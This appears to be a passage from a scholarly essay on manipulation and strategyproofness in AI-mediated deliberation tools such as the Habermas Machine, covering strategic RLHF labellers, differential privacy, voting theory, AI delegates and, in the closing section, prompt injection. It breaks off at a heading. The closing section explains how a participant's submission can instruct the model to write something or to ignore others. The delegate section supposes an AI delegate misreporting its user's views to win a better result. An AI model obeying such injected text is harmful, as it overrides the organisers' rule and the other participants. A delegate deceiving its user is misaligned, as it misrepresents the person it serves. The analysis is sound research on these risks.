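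Averaging limits how much a participant can gain by lying, provided that reports must fall on a fixed scale. Suppose n residents report positions from 0 to 1, the rule returns the mean, and a resident's utility falls by the distance between the result and her position. Changing one report moves the mean by at most 1/n, so a lie gains at most 0.2 in a group of five and 0.001 in a group of 1,000. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that if people may report any number, one person can move the average wherever she likes.

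A language model that reads n texts has no default limit on how much one of them can affect its output. It might give one vivid submission out of 1,000 more weight than all the others combined, or reverse its recommendation because of a single sentence. A large group therefore doesn't prevent manipulation by itself, and the organisers have to build a limit into the design.

### Why small gains might be acceptable

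Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, argue that people often ignore small gains from lying. Lying may make them uncomfortable, working out a useful lie takes effort, and someone who doesn't know how others will vote may not bother for a small expected benefit. This argument is plausible for complicated lies but less reassuring for exaggeration, which takes little effort in prose and many people would hardly call lying. If everybody exaggerates, the combined effect can be large even though each person gains little.

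A voting rule needs randomness to limit gains in this way. If a deterministic rule can be manipulated at all, some voter can change the outcome from A to B, which she prefers, by casting a false ballot. Her ranking is consistent with valuing B at almost 1 and A at almost 0, in which case she gains almost the maximum. The mean avoids this problem only because of the assumption that utility changes gradually along the scale.

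Birrell and Pass show how to add the necessary noise to any voting rule. For each outcome, their method counts how many ballots would have to change for that outcome to win. It then draws an outcome at random, with probabilities that fall steadily to zero as this number rises. With k outcomes and a permitted gain of γ, it never returns an outcome more than about k(k + 1 + γ)/γ ballots away from winning. For 100 million voters, three outcomes and a permitted gain of 0.001, this limit is about 12,000 ballots, a negligible share of the electorate. For the 16 candidate statements that the Habermas Machine drafts and a permitted gain of 0.1, the limit is about 2,700 ballots, more than most consultations receive.

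To limit how much a voter can gain, the noise has to affect close votes. Suppose a noisy rule returned the correct winner at least 90 per cent of the time on every set of ballots. The voter who can change the winner from A to B would then get B at least 90 per cent of the time by lying and at most 10 per cent of the time by being honest, so she could gain about 0.8.

### Strategic labellers in language-model training

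The nearest direct use of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on a language-model system concerns how such models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of responses. Software uses their choices to estimate how much they value different responses. Training then produces a policy (a rule for choosing responses) that favours those with high estimated value. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labellers choose their answers to influence the policy.

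In their model, each response has a known list of features, and each of k labellers attaches a weight to every feature. A labeller's value for a response is the weighted sum of its features. She compares n pairs of responses that the organisers picked in advance. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the more she prefers one response, the more consistently she chooses it. A strategic labeller answers as if she had different weights. A method is strategyproof if a labeller who cares about the final policy always does best by using her true weights. The group's welfare is the average of the labellers' values.

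Existing methods fail this test in very small examples. Suppose Ann cares only about the first of two features and Ben only about the second. Response A scores ½ on both features, while response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people answer honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the method picks A. If Ann answers as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total drops to ½ and the method picks B, which gives her ¾ instead of ½.

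One labeller can do far more damage than this. Consider Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that picks the policy with the highest average value under cautious estimates. Suppose ten labellers each value response A at about 0.1, and an eleventh, Ann, values it at 0. Response B is worth 0.01 to Ann and nothing to the others, but it scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If Ann answers as though she cared only about that feature, and as strongly as the model allows, B's estimated total just exceeds A's. The method then picks B, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. The example works because the ten honest labellers have weak preferences and the method lets Ann claim a very strong one.

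It also shows a weakness of approximate strategyproofness. Ann gains only 0.01, so a rule that limited each person's gain from lying to 0.01 would allow her lie, even though it makes the others lose nearly everything.

### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however many comparisons the labellers make. The proof turns any election into a training problem. Each alternative becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeller who values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method then gives a strategyproof voting rule.

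If the policy is deterministic, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies, so the rule either has a dictator or can return at most two responses. If there is a dictator, everyone else may rank his favourite last and his second choice first. The rule then returns his favourite, which has a total value of about 1, even though his second choice has a total value of almost k. If only two responses are possible, all the labellers may value both at almost nothing.

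Policies can also be random, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover random policies. The short version of the proof cites only that theorem, but the full proof uses Gibbard's 1978 theorem on lotteries, which allows only mixtures of one-person and two-outcome rules. The proof then considers a case like the one Dutta and colleagues imagined, in which everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. A rule that returns one person's favourite never picks the shared second choice, and if there are many alternatives, a random pair of them rarely includes it. The expected total is then about 1 instead of almost k.

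This step overlooks some rules that depend on one person. Drawing a labeller at random and tossing a coin between her first and second choices is also strategyproof, and it would return the shared choice half the time. But the limit of 1/k still holds, because we can rank more private favourites ahead of the shared choice. Averaged over all the ways of naming the alternatives, a strategyproof rule can't give a labeller's hundredth choice a better chance than any of the 99 above it. So if every labeller has 99 private favourites, there is an example in which the shared choice wins only about 1 per cent of the time.

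### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to cases where a policy can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then makes each feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if its weight is negative.

Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. It estimates each labeller's weights from her comparisons and draws a margin of error around the estimates.
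2. It considers every combination of weights within these margins and takes the median weight for each feature.
3. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the estimates were exact, this method would be strategyproof. With an odd number of labellers, the median weight of a feature is positive when most labellers' weights are positive, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, much like deciding each claim in a statement separately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar structure in ordinary RLHF, which converges to a strategyproof rule that votes on each issue separately if labellers can choose only which response to favour, and not how consistently they favour it.

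In practice, estimation errors give labellers a reason to exaggerate. If Ann mildly favours a feature, her comparisons may leave it unclear whether her weight is positive, and the cautious third step may count it as negative. She can prevent this by answering as if she felt strongly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most she can gain is a constant times

κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. κ measures how well the pairs she sees reveal her values for every possible policy. The measure has to cover every policy because a false report could lead to any of them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit.

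If the labellers are honest, the loss of welfare has a similar bound with two terms. The first is proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k) and shrinks as more labellers take part. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k√((d + log(k/δ))/n), so a larger group needs many more comparisons from each labeller to keep it small.

The first part requires the median weight to approach the mean as the group grows. The paper derives this from the assumption that extreme weights are rare, but that assumption isn't enough. If 60 per cent of labellers have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40 per cent have a weight of 3, the mean approaches 0.6 and the median approaches −1. The method then favours a mild majority over a minority that cares three times as much, however many labellers take part. Convergence to the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, such as a symmetric spread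 of weights.

The limit of 1/k also applies to consensus statements, because its proof uses only people's values for the possible outcomes. An aggregator has to work for people with all kinds of values, so if each of five residents always does best by writing honestly, the worst-case statement has a fifth of the welfare of the best one.

The remedy carries over less well. A resident who writes 65 words gives much less evidence than a labeller who compares hundreds of pairs, so the margins of error would be wide. She also influences which statements the model drafts, whereas the labellers can't influence which pairs they see. And claims in a statement often can't be combined freely, for example when they concern buses and cycle lanes that share the town's limited budget. The remedy would fit better if an aggregator asked residents to compare prepared statements that differed in a few independent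 respects, such as the starting time of the charge and the design of its signs.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each participant's influence, and so limits how much she can gain and how much she can harm others. Computer scientists developed it to protect people whose data an algorithm uses. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's submission never multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by more than e^ε. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that someone with little effect on the result has little reason to lie.

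Since the limit holds for every outcome, it also holds for averages over outcomes. If utilities run from 0 to 1, then

expected utility from lying ≤ e^ε × expected utility from honesty

For ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so lying can raise a participant's expected utility by at most 10.5 per cent over being honest. The gain is therefore at most about 10.5 per cent of the maximum utility. This limit roughly halves when the condition is also applied to the outcomes she dislikes. At most, a lie could then raise the combined probability of the statements she favours from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. A lie also can't reduce anyone else's expected utility by more than about 10 per cent, so Ann couldn't have ruined the result for the ten other labellers.

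The standard way to choose from a list under this condition is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced. Give each candidate statement s a score q(s), such as the number of residents who support it. Let Δ be the most that one resident can change any score, which is 1 in this case. The mechanism draws a statement with

probability proportional to e^(ε·q(s)/(2Δ))

*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) gives the short proof that this is private. One submission changes each statement's weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no statement's probability changes by a factor of more than e^ε. The formula is the same as for sampling at a temperature of 2Δ/ε. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the temperature is 20, so a statement needs about 14 more supporters than another to be twice as likely to be chosen.

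This is hard on small groups. Suppose there are 16 candidates, one of which has the support of 60 per cent of residents while the other 15 have 40 per cent each. With ε = 0.1, the chance that the mechanism picks the best candidate is as follows:

| Residents | Chance of the best candidate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 300 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Picking at random would give 6.25 per cent, so the mechanism almost ignores what a group of five people write. This is unavoidable at such a strict setting, because each person has almost no influence and the combined influence of five people is still small.

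The winner's possible shortfall in support grows slowly as the list of candidates gets longer. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2013) show that, with probability at least 1 − β, the winner's score among m candidates falls short of the best score by at most (2Δ/ε) ln(m/β). For 16 candidates, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 115 supporters, and doubling the list adds only 14. Even for all 10^1000 statements that a model could write in 200 tokens, the bound would be about 46,000, less than 5 per cent of a city of a million, though no computer could score that many statements.

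### Protecting the list of candidates

The calculation above assumes that the candidates don't depend on the submissions. Suppose the generator drafts a statement about night nurses only if one particular resident mentions them. By staying silent, she reduces that statement's probability from a positive number to zero, which is a larger change than any factor of e^ε. Adding noise to the vote doesn't help, because she has changed what people are voting on. Drawing the drafts at random isn't enough either. A language model may give every possible statement some chance, but mentioning an idea can multiply that chance enormously.

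Organisers could draw up the list without using the submissions, or generate it by a process that is itself differentially private. In the second case, the values of ε for each step add up. Pai and Roth note that combining two ε-private steps gives a 2ε-private procedure. If an aggregator drafted statements, held a vote, redrafted the statements after critiques and held another vote, with ε = 0.1 at each of the four steps, the total would be 0.4. The simple limit on the gain from lying would then rise from 10.5 per cent for one step to 49 per cent for all four.

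The limit also weakens when people act together. If ten residents coordinate their submissions, or one resident submits under ten names, the factor for ε = 0.1 becomes e, so the probability of an outcome could almost triple. This still protects against collusion better than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule does.

A more basic objection is that differential privacy makes every submission nearly as good as every other. A resident has little reason to lie, but she also has little reason to think carefully or to write anything. Roth describes a way round this for auctions. The mechanism chooses a price privately and then makes each bid binding, so a bidder who exaggerates may have to buy at a price above what the item is worth to her. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) goes further and achieves exact strategyproofness without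 payments in problems such as pricing and locating facilities. Its method occasionally replaces the private mechanism with one that punishes lying, and the loss compared with the ideal outcome is of the order of 1/√n.

Everyone gets the same consensus statement, so the punishment would have to come through the statement itself. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries would then apply again to exact strategyproofness, unless there are restrictions on how people may value the statements. Organisers could instead attach a personal consequence, such as listing as signatories everyone whose submission supports the final statement. A resident who misrepresented her views might then find her name under a statement she rejects, but this would deter only people who care about that.

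### The geometric median of opinions

An aggregator could also use a text-embedding model to represent each submission as a point in a many-dimensional space, then write a statement for a central point. The geometric median, which has the smallest total distance to all the submissions, is a natural choice. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as the point where the pulls balance if every participant pulls towards her own position with equal force. Moving further away in the same direction doesn't strengthen a participant's pull, so neither she nor any minority group can drag the result wherever they like. With an average, a single participant could do so if there were no limit on the positions she could submit.

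But a participant can still gain by changing the direction of her pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this gain as the ratio of her distance from the result when she is honest to her distance when she lies. The ratio is about 1.15 in a simple example with three participants, but they prove that it has no upper limit when positions vary in two or more dimensions.

The ratio is limited for most large groups if the others' positions are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The limit depends on how polarised the group is. When opinions are spread mainly along one line, the result is easier to move along that line than in other directions. Let Λ be the greatest resistance to movement divided by the least. The limit that El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) and Λ. For Λ = 4, it is between 1.25 and 4, and for Λ = 100, between about 5 and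 100.

In the town, residents may disagree strongly about the size of the charge and only slightly about exemptions. A resident who cares equally about both does best to write mainly about the charge, where her pull has more effect. If everyone does this, the submissions look even more polarised, which strengthens the incentive to do it again. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this cycle could make voters ignore every issue except the most divisive one. Rescaling the space to weaken pulls along polarised directions would help, but finding the right scaling is an open problem.

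These ratios overstate the danger from one person acting alone. In a large group, one participant can move the geometric median only a short distance. She can reduce her distance from the result by a factor of five only if she was already very close to it, so the statement would hardly change.

A more serious problem is that the theory measures satisfaction by distance between points. For an aggregator, this would mean that residents prefer whichever statement is closer to their own submission in the embedding. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, and two statements that differ only by the word "not" may be close together. The guarantee would apply more naturally if residents placed themselves on a few agreed scales, but then the aggregator could also use the median on each scale, which is exactly strategyproof when preferences are separable and single-peaked.

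### Strategyproofness in large groups

The limits so far apply to every possible combination of submissions, or nearly all of them. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) propose a weaker standard, which requires honesty to be only approximately best in a large enough group. Participants judge their options using a probability distribution over the others' reports, without knowing the actual reports. The standard is modeled on a buyer in a large market, who takes prices as given because her own purchases barely affect them.

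An ordinary vote on a fixed list can meet this standard without added noise. A false ballot helps only when the other votes are nearly tied, and such ties become rare as the group grows. If each of the other residents backs one of two leading statements at random, they split evenly 25 per cent of the time when there are ten of them and 2.5 per cent of the time when there are 1,000.

Azevedo and Budish mainly analyze anonymous mechanisms, in which a participant's outcome depends only on her own report and the distribution of all reports. An aggregator that reads each submission separately and counts the results is anonymous. An aggregator that reads all the submissions in a single prompt may not be anonymous, because their order can affect what the model writes, but shuffling them at random would fix this.

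Free text fits the other assumptions less well. In a large group of independent participants, any idea that has a fixed chance of occurring to each of them will almost certainly occur to somebody. Withholding the idea of an exemption would then achieve nothing, because another resident would mention it. In a real consultation, though, only one resident may know when the hospital's late shift ends, and her silence can still change the list of statements. Participants may also copy their submissions from a campaign group's template, in which case they aren't independent. The Habermas Machine's groups of about five are far too small for the standard to apply, and the proposal to seat 1,000 residents at virtual tables of ten would also start with groups that are too small.

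## What a participant must know to manipulate the result

A participant who could gain by misreporting still has to recognise that she could and find a misreport that benefits her. She needs to know how the rule works, what the others will submit, and how to search through the ballots or texts she could submit.

She may also need to predict other people's strategies. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) describes a murder trial in the Roman senate in about 105 CE. The senators were split between acquittal, banishment and death, and the group for acquittal, led by Pliny the Younger, was slightly larger than each of the others. The usual vote on guilt, followed by one on punishment, would probably have led to banishment. Pliny persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote, which his side would have won if everyone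 had voted sincerely. But the supporters of the death penalty expected an acquittal and voted for banishment instead.

### Rules that make the search hard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that the difficulty of working out how to vote could protect an election even if the manipulator knew every other ballot. They first showed that many familiar rules lack this protection, because a simple method finds a ballot that makes the manipulator's preferred option win whenever one exists. She puts that option at the top, then fills each place below it with an option that can go there without overtaking hers. If she reaches a place where no remaining option can go, no ballot can make her option win.

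This method gives the A supporter among the seven Borda voters the lie described earlier. If she put B second, B would beat A by ten points to nine, so she puts C second and B last. The method also works for plurality and for maximin, which picks the option that does best in its worst head-to-head comparison.

A successful manipulation can be hard to find under second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations have used to rank players. Under Copeland's method, an option's score is the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses. The second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options that each tied option has beaten. Moving an option up the ballot can therefore help its rivals, because they get credit for beating a stronger option. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful manipulation of this rule is NP-complete. A solution is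 easy to check, but with every known method that is sure to find one, the work can grow explosively as the number of options increases.

With few options, the manipulator can try every ballot. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, but the 16 candidate statements that the Habermas Machine drafts have about 21 trillion, which would take eight months to check at a million per second. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that most manipulable elections might be easy to manipulate, or that shortcuts might work well in practice. They pointed out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too.

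### How often a random lie works

The main reply to the hardness argument is that a manipulator may not need a clever search. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, suppose that every voter's true ranking is random and that one voter replaces hers with another random ranking. Let Mᵢ be the probability that voter i gains from doing this. They prove that, for three alternatives,

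M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C·ε⁶

Here C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters. ε is the share of ballot combinations on which the winner would have to change for the rule to become a dictatorship or have only two possible winners. A voter picked at random therefore succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n. If the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike, ε² replaces ε⁶ and the constant is much larger.

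In a small example, three people vote by plurality, and ties go to the earlier letter. A voter who ranks B, C, A can gain by voting dishonestly only if one of the others votes for A and the other for C, because her honest vote would then create a three-way tie that A wins. A voter who ranks C, B, A can gain only if the others vote for A and B. Any given voter is in one of these situations 7.4 per cent of the time, and a random ballot would then improve her result a third of the time. Each Mᵢ is therefore about 2.5 per cent.

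The proof follows Gibbard's, with approximations at each step. If random lies rarely succeed, the choice between A and B can depend only slightly on how people rank C. A collective ranking built from comparisons of pairs will then rarely contain a cycle. By a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, such a ranking must either nearly have a dictator or almost always put the same alternative at the top or at the bottom.

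With three alternatives, this result doesn't affect the hardness argument, because anyone can try all six rankings. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended it to neutral rules with four or more alternatives in *The Geometry of Manipulation*. If a manipulator randomly reorders four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, her chance of success falls no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and alternatives grow. They concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

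Neutrality is a strong condition for an aggregator, which may refuse to return offensive statements however many people want them. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition. If a rule is at least ε away from every strategyproof rule, they prove that the probability that somebody can gain by misreporting is at least

ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

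for n voters and k alternatives. With five residents and 16 statements, this is less than 10⁻²⁸⁵. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible numbers. Their result rules out the hope that manipulable situations become exponentially rare as elections grow, but it gives no useful estimate for a group of five.

All these theorems also assume that every ranking is equally likely. Some such assumption is necessary, because for any rule there is a pattern of opinion under which nobody can gain by lying. Friedgut and colleagues add that even if a random voter often succeeds, this may be because a few voters have easy manipulations while most have none. A random lie is useful only to someone who can check beforehand whether it works, which requires knowing the other ballots.

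### Networks that learn to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well a manipulator can do with limited information about the election. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network chose a ballot based on one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of partial information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. They measured the average gain over honest voting as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal manipulator with full information would gain.

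Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place rankings, was hard for the networks to manipulate, although the ideal manipulator did well against it. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax and Split Cycle. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle discards the weakest victory in every majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated.

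What the networks knew mattered a great deal:

- Knowing only who would win each head-to-head contest was enough to manipulate all eight rules profitably in two of the three kinds of simulated electorate. Adding the margins helped much only against Borda and a related rule.
- With six candidates, knowing the number of first places was of almost no use except against plurality.
- Knowing only who would win if everyone were honest gave the networks 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but little or nothing under Minimax and Split Cycle.

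In the third kind of electorate, voters and candidates had random positions on a plane, and voters preferred closer candidates. Even the best networks couldn't learn to manipulate Minimax or Split Cycle profitably there. This is encouraging for issues on which opinions have some spatial structure.

These results suggest that limiting what voters know prevents manipulation better than making a manipulation hard to compute. When ballots are complete rankings, Minimax is the same rule as maximin, and a voter with full knowledge can manipulate it using the simple method of Bartholdi and colleagues. The networks learned to manipulate the Nanson rule in two of the three kinds of electorate, even though finding a manipulation of it is NP-hard (at least as difficult as an NP-complete problem) when the number of candidates can grow.

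Holliday and colleagues did not test the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. The Schulze winner is always one of the Split Cycle winners, so the method may share some of Split Cycle's resistance to manipulation, but this isn't guaranteed. Stable Voting also always picks from the Split Cycle winners, and it was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters allows exact ties between candidates.

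### Language models as strategic voters

A language model could help a participant with the search, or vote in her place. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test of how well models do this. The test has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. The researchers give the model its assigned preferences, the rule, the tie-break and the other four ballots, and the model submits a ballot. A program checks every possible ballot, so the researchers know whether a false ballot would get a better result under those preferences and whether the model found one. In half the elections no false ballot helps, so they can also count how often a model misreports its preferences for no benefit.

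Each election comes with four different instructions: to vote sincerely, to get the best possible winner, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory. Four models would give 9,600 responses. The paper presents the test but no results for any language model, so its success rates are only for simple baselines. A voter who submits a random valid ballot gains in 22 per cent of the manipulable elections:

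| Rule | Random ballot succeeds |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

These rates leave out the elections in which no lie could work, so they don't measure how manipulable each rule is overall. Borda is at the bottom of the table, yet it was among the easiest rules for the neural networks to manipulate. A smaller share of its ballots are profitable, but a learner can find those ballots more easily.

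Success on this test would mainly show that a model can apply a voting rule correctly. There are at most 120 rankings to check, so a model that can write and run a short program can check them all without reasoning about strategy. The task would be harder in a real consultation, where nobody gives the model the other four ballots.

### What participants in an aggregator know

In the Habermas Machine, participants write their first opinions without seeing anyone else's, which makes some lies risky. When the five residents chose between a charge that exempts care workers (A), no charge (B) and a charge for everyone (C), the third resident preferred B to A and A to C. By ranking A last instead of second, this resident turned a certain win for A into a coin toss between A and B.

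But suppose the fifth resident ranks the options C, B, A instead of B, C, A. A still wins if everyone is honest. If the third resident tells the same lie, all three options tie, and C, her last choice, wins a third of the time. Suppose B is worth 1 to her, A 0.8 and C 0. The lie gains her 0.1 in the original situation and loses her 0.2 in the new one. She should lie only if she thinks the new situation is less than one-third likely.

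Exaggeration requires much less information. If a statement's position is roughly an average of people's opinions, a resident only has to know that most of her neighbours are less keen on the charge than she is. She could learn this from a local newspaper. She might exaggerate too much, but she doesn't need to know anyone's full ranking or how close the vote will be.

Each participant writes her critique after seeing a draft that the machine based on five opinions, including her own. If the draft supports the charge although she opposed it, she can infer that most of the others probably support it. She can also aim her critique at the specific sentence she wants to change.

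Participants would learn more from repeated use, though probably slowly. The neural networks trained for about 600 rounds on average, with 512 elections in each, and after each election they received feedback on which ballots would have been best. A resident who takes part twice a year gets only a few examples and never finds out what would have happened if she had written something else.

An organisation with its own copy of the machine could search for the wording that works best. It could invent 50 plausible sets of opinions for the other participants, run 20 versions of its own submission against each, and choose the version with the best average result. That would take 1,000 runs, and the organisation wouldn't need to understand why one version works better. It could then give the wording to its members.

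### Keeping the model secret

Organisers could make it harder to find a misreport that works by concealing the model, its instructions or the weight it gives to different groups. But a participant still has the same reason to misreport, and she may act on a guess. A wrong guess can produce a statement that is worse for everyone, including her.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The Habermas Machine's researchers have published their questions and data, and, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, ordinary chatbots could be instructed to work in a similar way. Even an inexact imitation could help a participant compare possible submissions. Staff, contractors and frequent participants would also know more about the system than everyone else. If secrecy prevents only people without this knowledge from manipulating the result, the result may be less fair than it would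 be under an open system.

According to the same paper, the opacity of language models can also undermine a statement's legitimacy, even without deliberate secrecy, and the designers want participants to understand how the system works. A resident who can't find out how much weight her submission had can't tell whether the organisers have treated her fairly. Keeping the model secret would make it harder for participants to manipulate the result, but it would also make manipulation by the organisers just as hard to detect.

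It makes more sense to publish the rule and keep the submissions confidential until they are all in. Residents can check the process afterwards, but they can't tailor their texts to their neighbours'. Organisers could also draw the weights at random from a published list after submissions close. This would make planning harder without hiding anything permanently, but the outcome would be a lottery, so Gibbard's theorem on lotteries would apply. Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the manipulator knows everything, reasoning that anyone protecting a voting procedure should make the most cautious assumptions. Organisers would be wise to assume the same when deciding how much to rely on secrecy.

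### AI delegates

Some people may soon let an AI system write their opinions for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform on which AI delegates take part in deliberations for their users. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and writes opinions based on them, often without consulting her again. It can read all the other opinions in a deliberation and propose a consensus statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every delegate ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

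This design removes most of the barriers to manipulation. Delegates can read the other opinions before ranking anything, and the platform shows how the delegates have ranked the statements. Users can change their delegate's opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A user could therefore try different rankings and keep the one that gives the result she likes best. She wouldn't need to understand the Schulze method, just as the random manipulator in the quantitative theorems doesn't need to understand the voting rule. People may also run their own delegates on the platform with any model and instructions.

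A participant could also exploit how the platform ranks new statements. When a delegate proposes one, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other delegates reconsider. If someone adds a divisive statement shortly before the deliberation closes, it gets a middle rank even from delegates whose users would hate it.

Low and colleagues worried that delegates would write statements to win instead of representing their users. They compared the platform's statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. When compared with a statement written in a single step, the platform's statement represented the delegates' opinions better in 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. Methods that separated writing from ranking reached at most 42 per cent. So writing to win did not seem to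 do much harm, but the comparison took the submitted opinions as given and couldn't show whether any were slanted.

At present, bland opinions seem a bigger problem than strategic ones. Delegates that wrote from their notes produced more similar opinions than those that had interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words. Users rarely correct their delegates, and only 8 of the 91 people whose platform-run delegates had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. A user would probably not notice if her delegate started to misreport her views to get her a better result.

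Delegates also weaken Birrell and Pass's argument that people won't bother to lie for a small gain, because a delegate can do the work, and its user may never have to decide to be dishonest.

### Honesty that is best on average

If participants don't know what the others will submit, organisers could aim for a weaker standard than strategyproofness. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each participant the highest expected utility, given her beliefs about the others and assuming that they are honest. She may still regret her honesty once she learns what they wrote. D'Aspremont and Peleg introduced an ordinal version, which requires honesty to maximise her expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking. They were studying rules that reflect how power is distributed in a committee, and had found that such a rule can be strategyproof only if the committee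 has exactly one minimal winning coalition (a group that can decide the outcome but couldn't if it lost any member).

Whether the weaker standard helps depends on what participants believe about one another's rankings. Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, show that a large class of rules meets it if everyone thinks all rankings of the alternatives are equally likely. But for almost all beliefs under which participants' rankings are independent of one another, only dictatorial rules meet it.

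In a plurality vote with three voters, a small change in what one voter believes about the others can make lying worthwhile. Suppose a resident prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and ties are settled by a random draw. If she thinks each of the other two is equally likely to vote for any option, Z has an 18.5 per cent chance of winning whether she votes for X or Y. Voting for Y wouldn't make Z less likely to win, so she does best to vote for X. But if she thinks each of the others will vote for Y with probability 0.4, and for X or Z with probability 0.3 each, Z's chance is 17 per cent if she votes for X and 15 per cent if she votes for Y. If Z is worth nothing to her, she then does better to vote for Y when it is worth more than about 96 per cent as much to her as X.

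Only people nearly indifferent between their first two choices have a reason to lie here. This fails the ordinal standard, which covers all utilities, but organisers might accept it if few residents like a compromise almost as much as their favourite.

The standard is easier to meet in some other settings. Kim considers alternatives that look alike in advance, so nobody has reason to expect one to be more popular than another. In that case, essentially any ranking-based rule that is efficient, as judged before people learn their own preferences, is Bayesian incentive compatible. Rules without a dictator can also meet the standard when beliefs are positively correlated, meaning that each resident expects the others to rank the statements somewhat as she does. For two participants, Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, found random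 rules that meet the standard for almost all independent beliefs, treat both people alike and never return an outcome when both prefer another. Unlike a random dictatorship, such a rule can choose an outcome that is neither person's favourite, so it might suit mediation between two neighbours.

When a town uses an aggregator, the assumption that alternatives look alike in advance is plausible for wording but not for policy. Before the model drafts anything, nobody knows which of several similar paragraphs will be popular, but most residents have some idea whether their neighbours want a charge. The first draft then gives residents more evidence about the group, so even if their beliefs were symmetric when they wrote their opinions, they probably aren't when they write their critiques.

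## Submissions that give the model instructions

A participant who misreports her preferences submits an opinion that somebody else could sincerely hold. She could instead submit instructions to the model, such as what to write or to ignore other participants, which security researchers call prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the organisers' instructions and the participants' submissions as one stretch of text, and may follow instructions in the submissions instead of only summarising them.

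Someone who misreports relies on the system to work as the organisers described. The resident who ranked the exempting charge last gained only if the machine read her ranking as she intended and counted it correctly. An injected instruction changes the rule the system follows. Organisers may have a proof that nobody can gain by exaggerating under the median, but that proof no longer applies if a language model is supposed to calculate the median and a submission stops it from doing so.

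A reader can usually recognize an instruction meant for the model but can't tell a false opinion from a sincere one. In the Habermas Machine, however, participants write privately for a model, so an attacker may not need to hide the instruction.

### A model that obeys the last instruction

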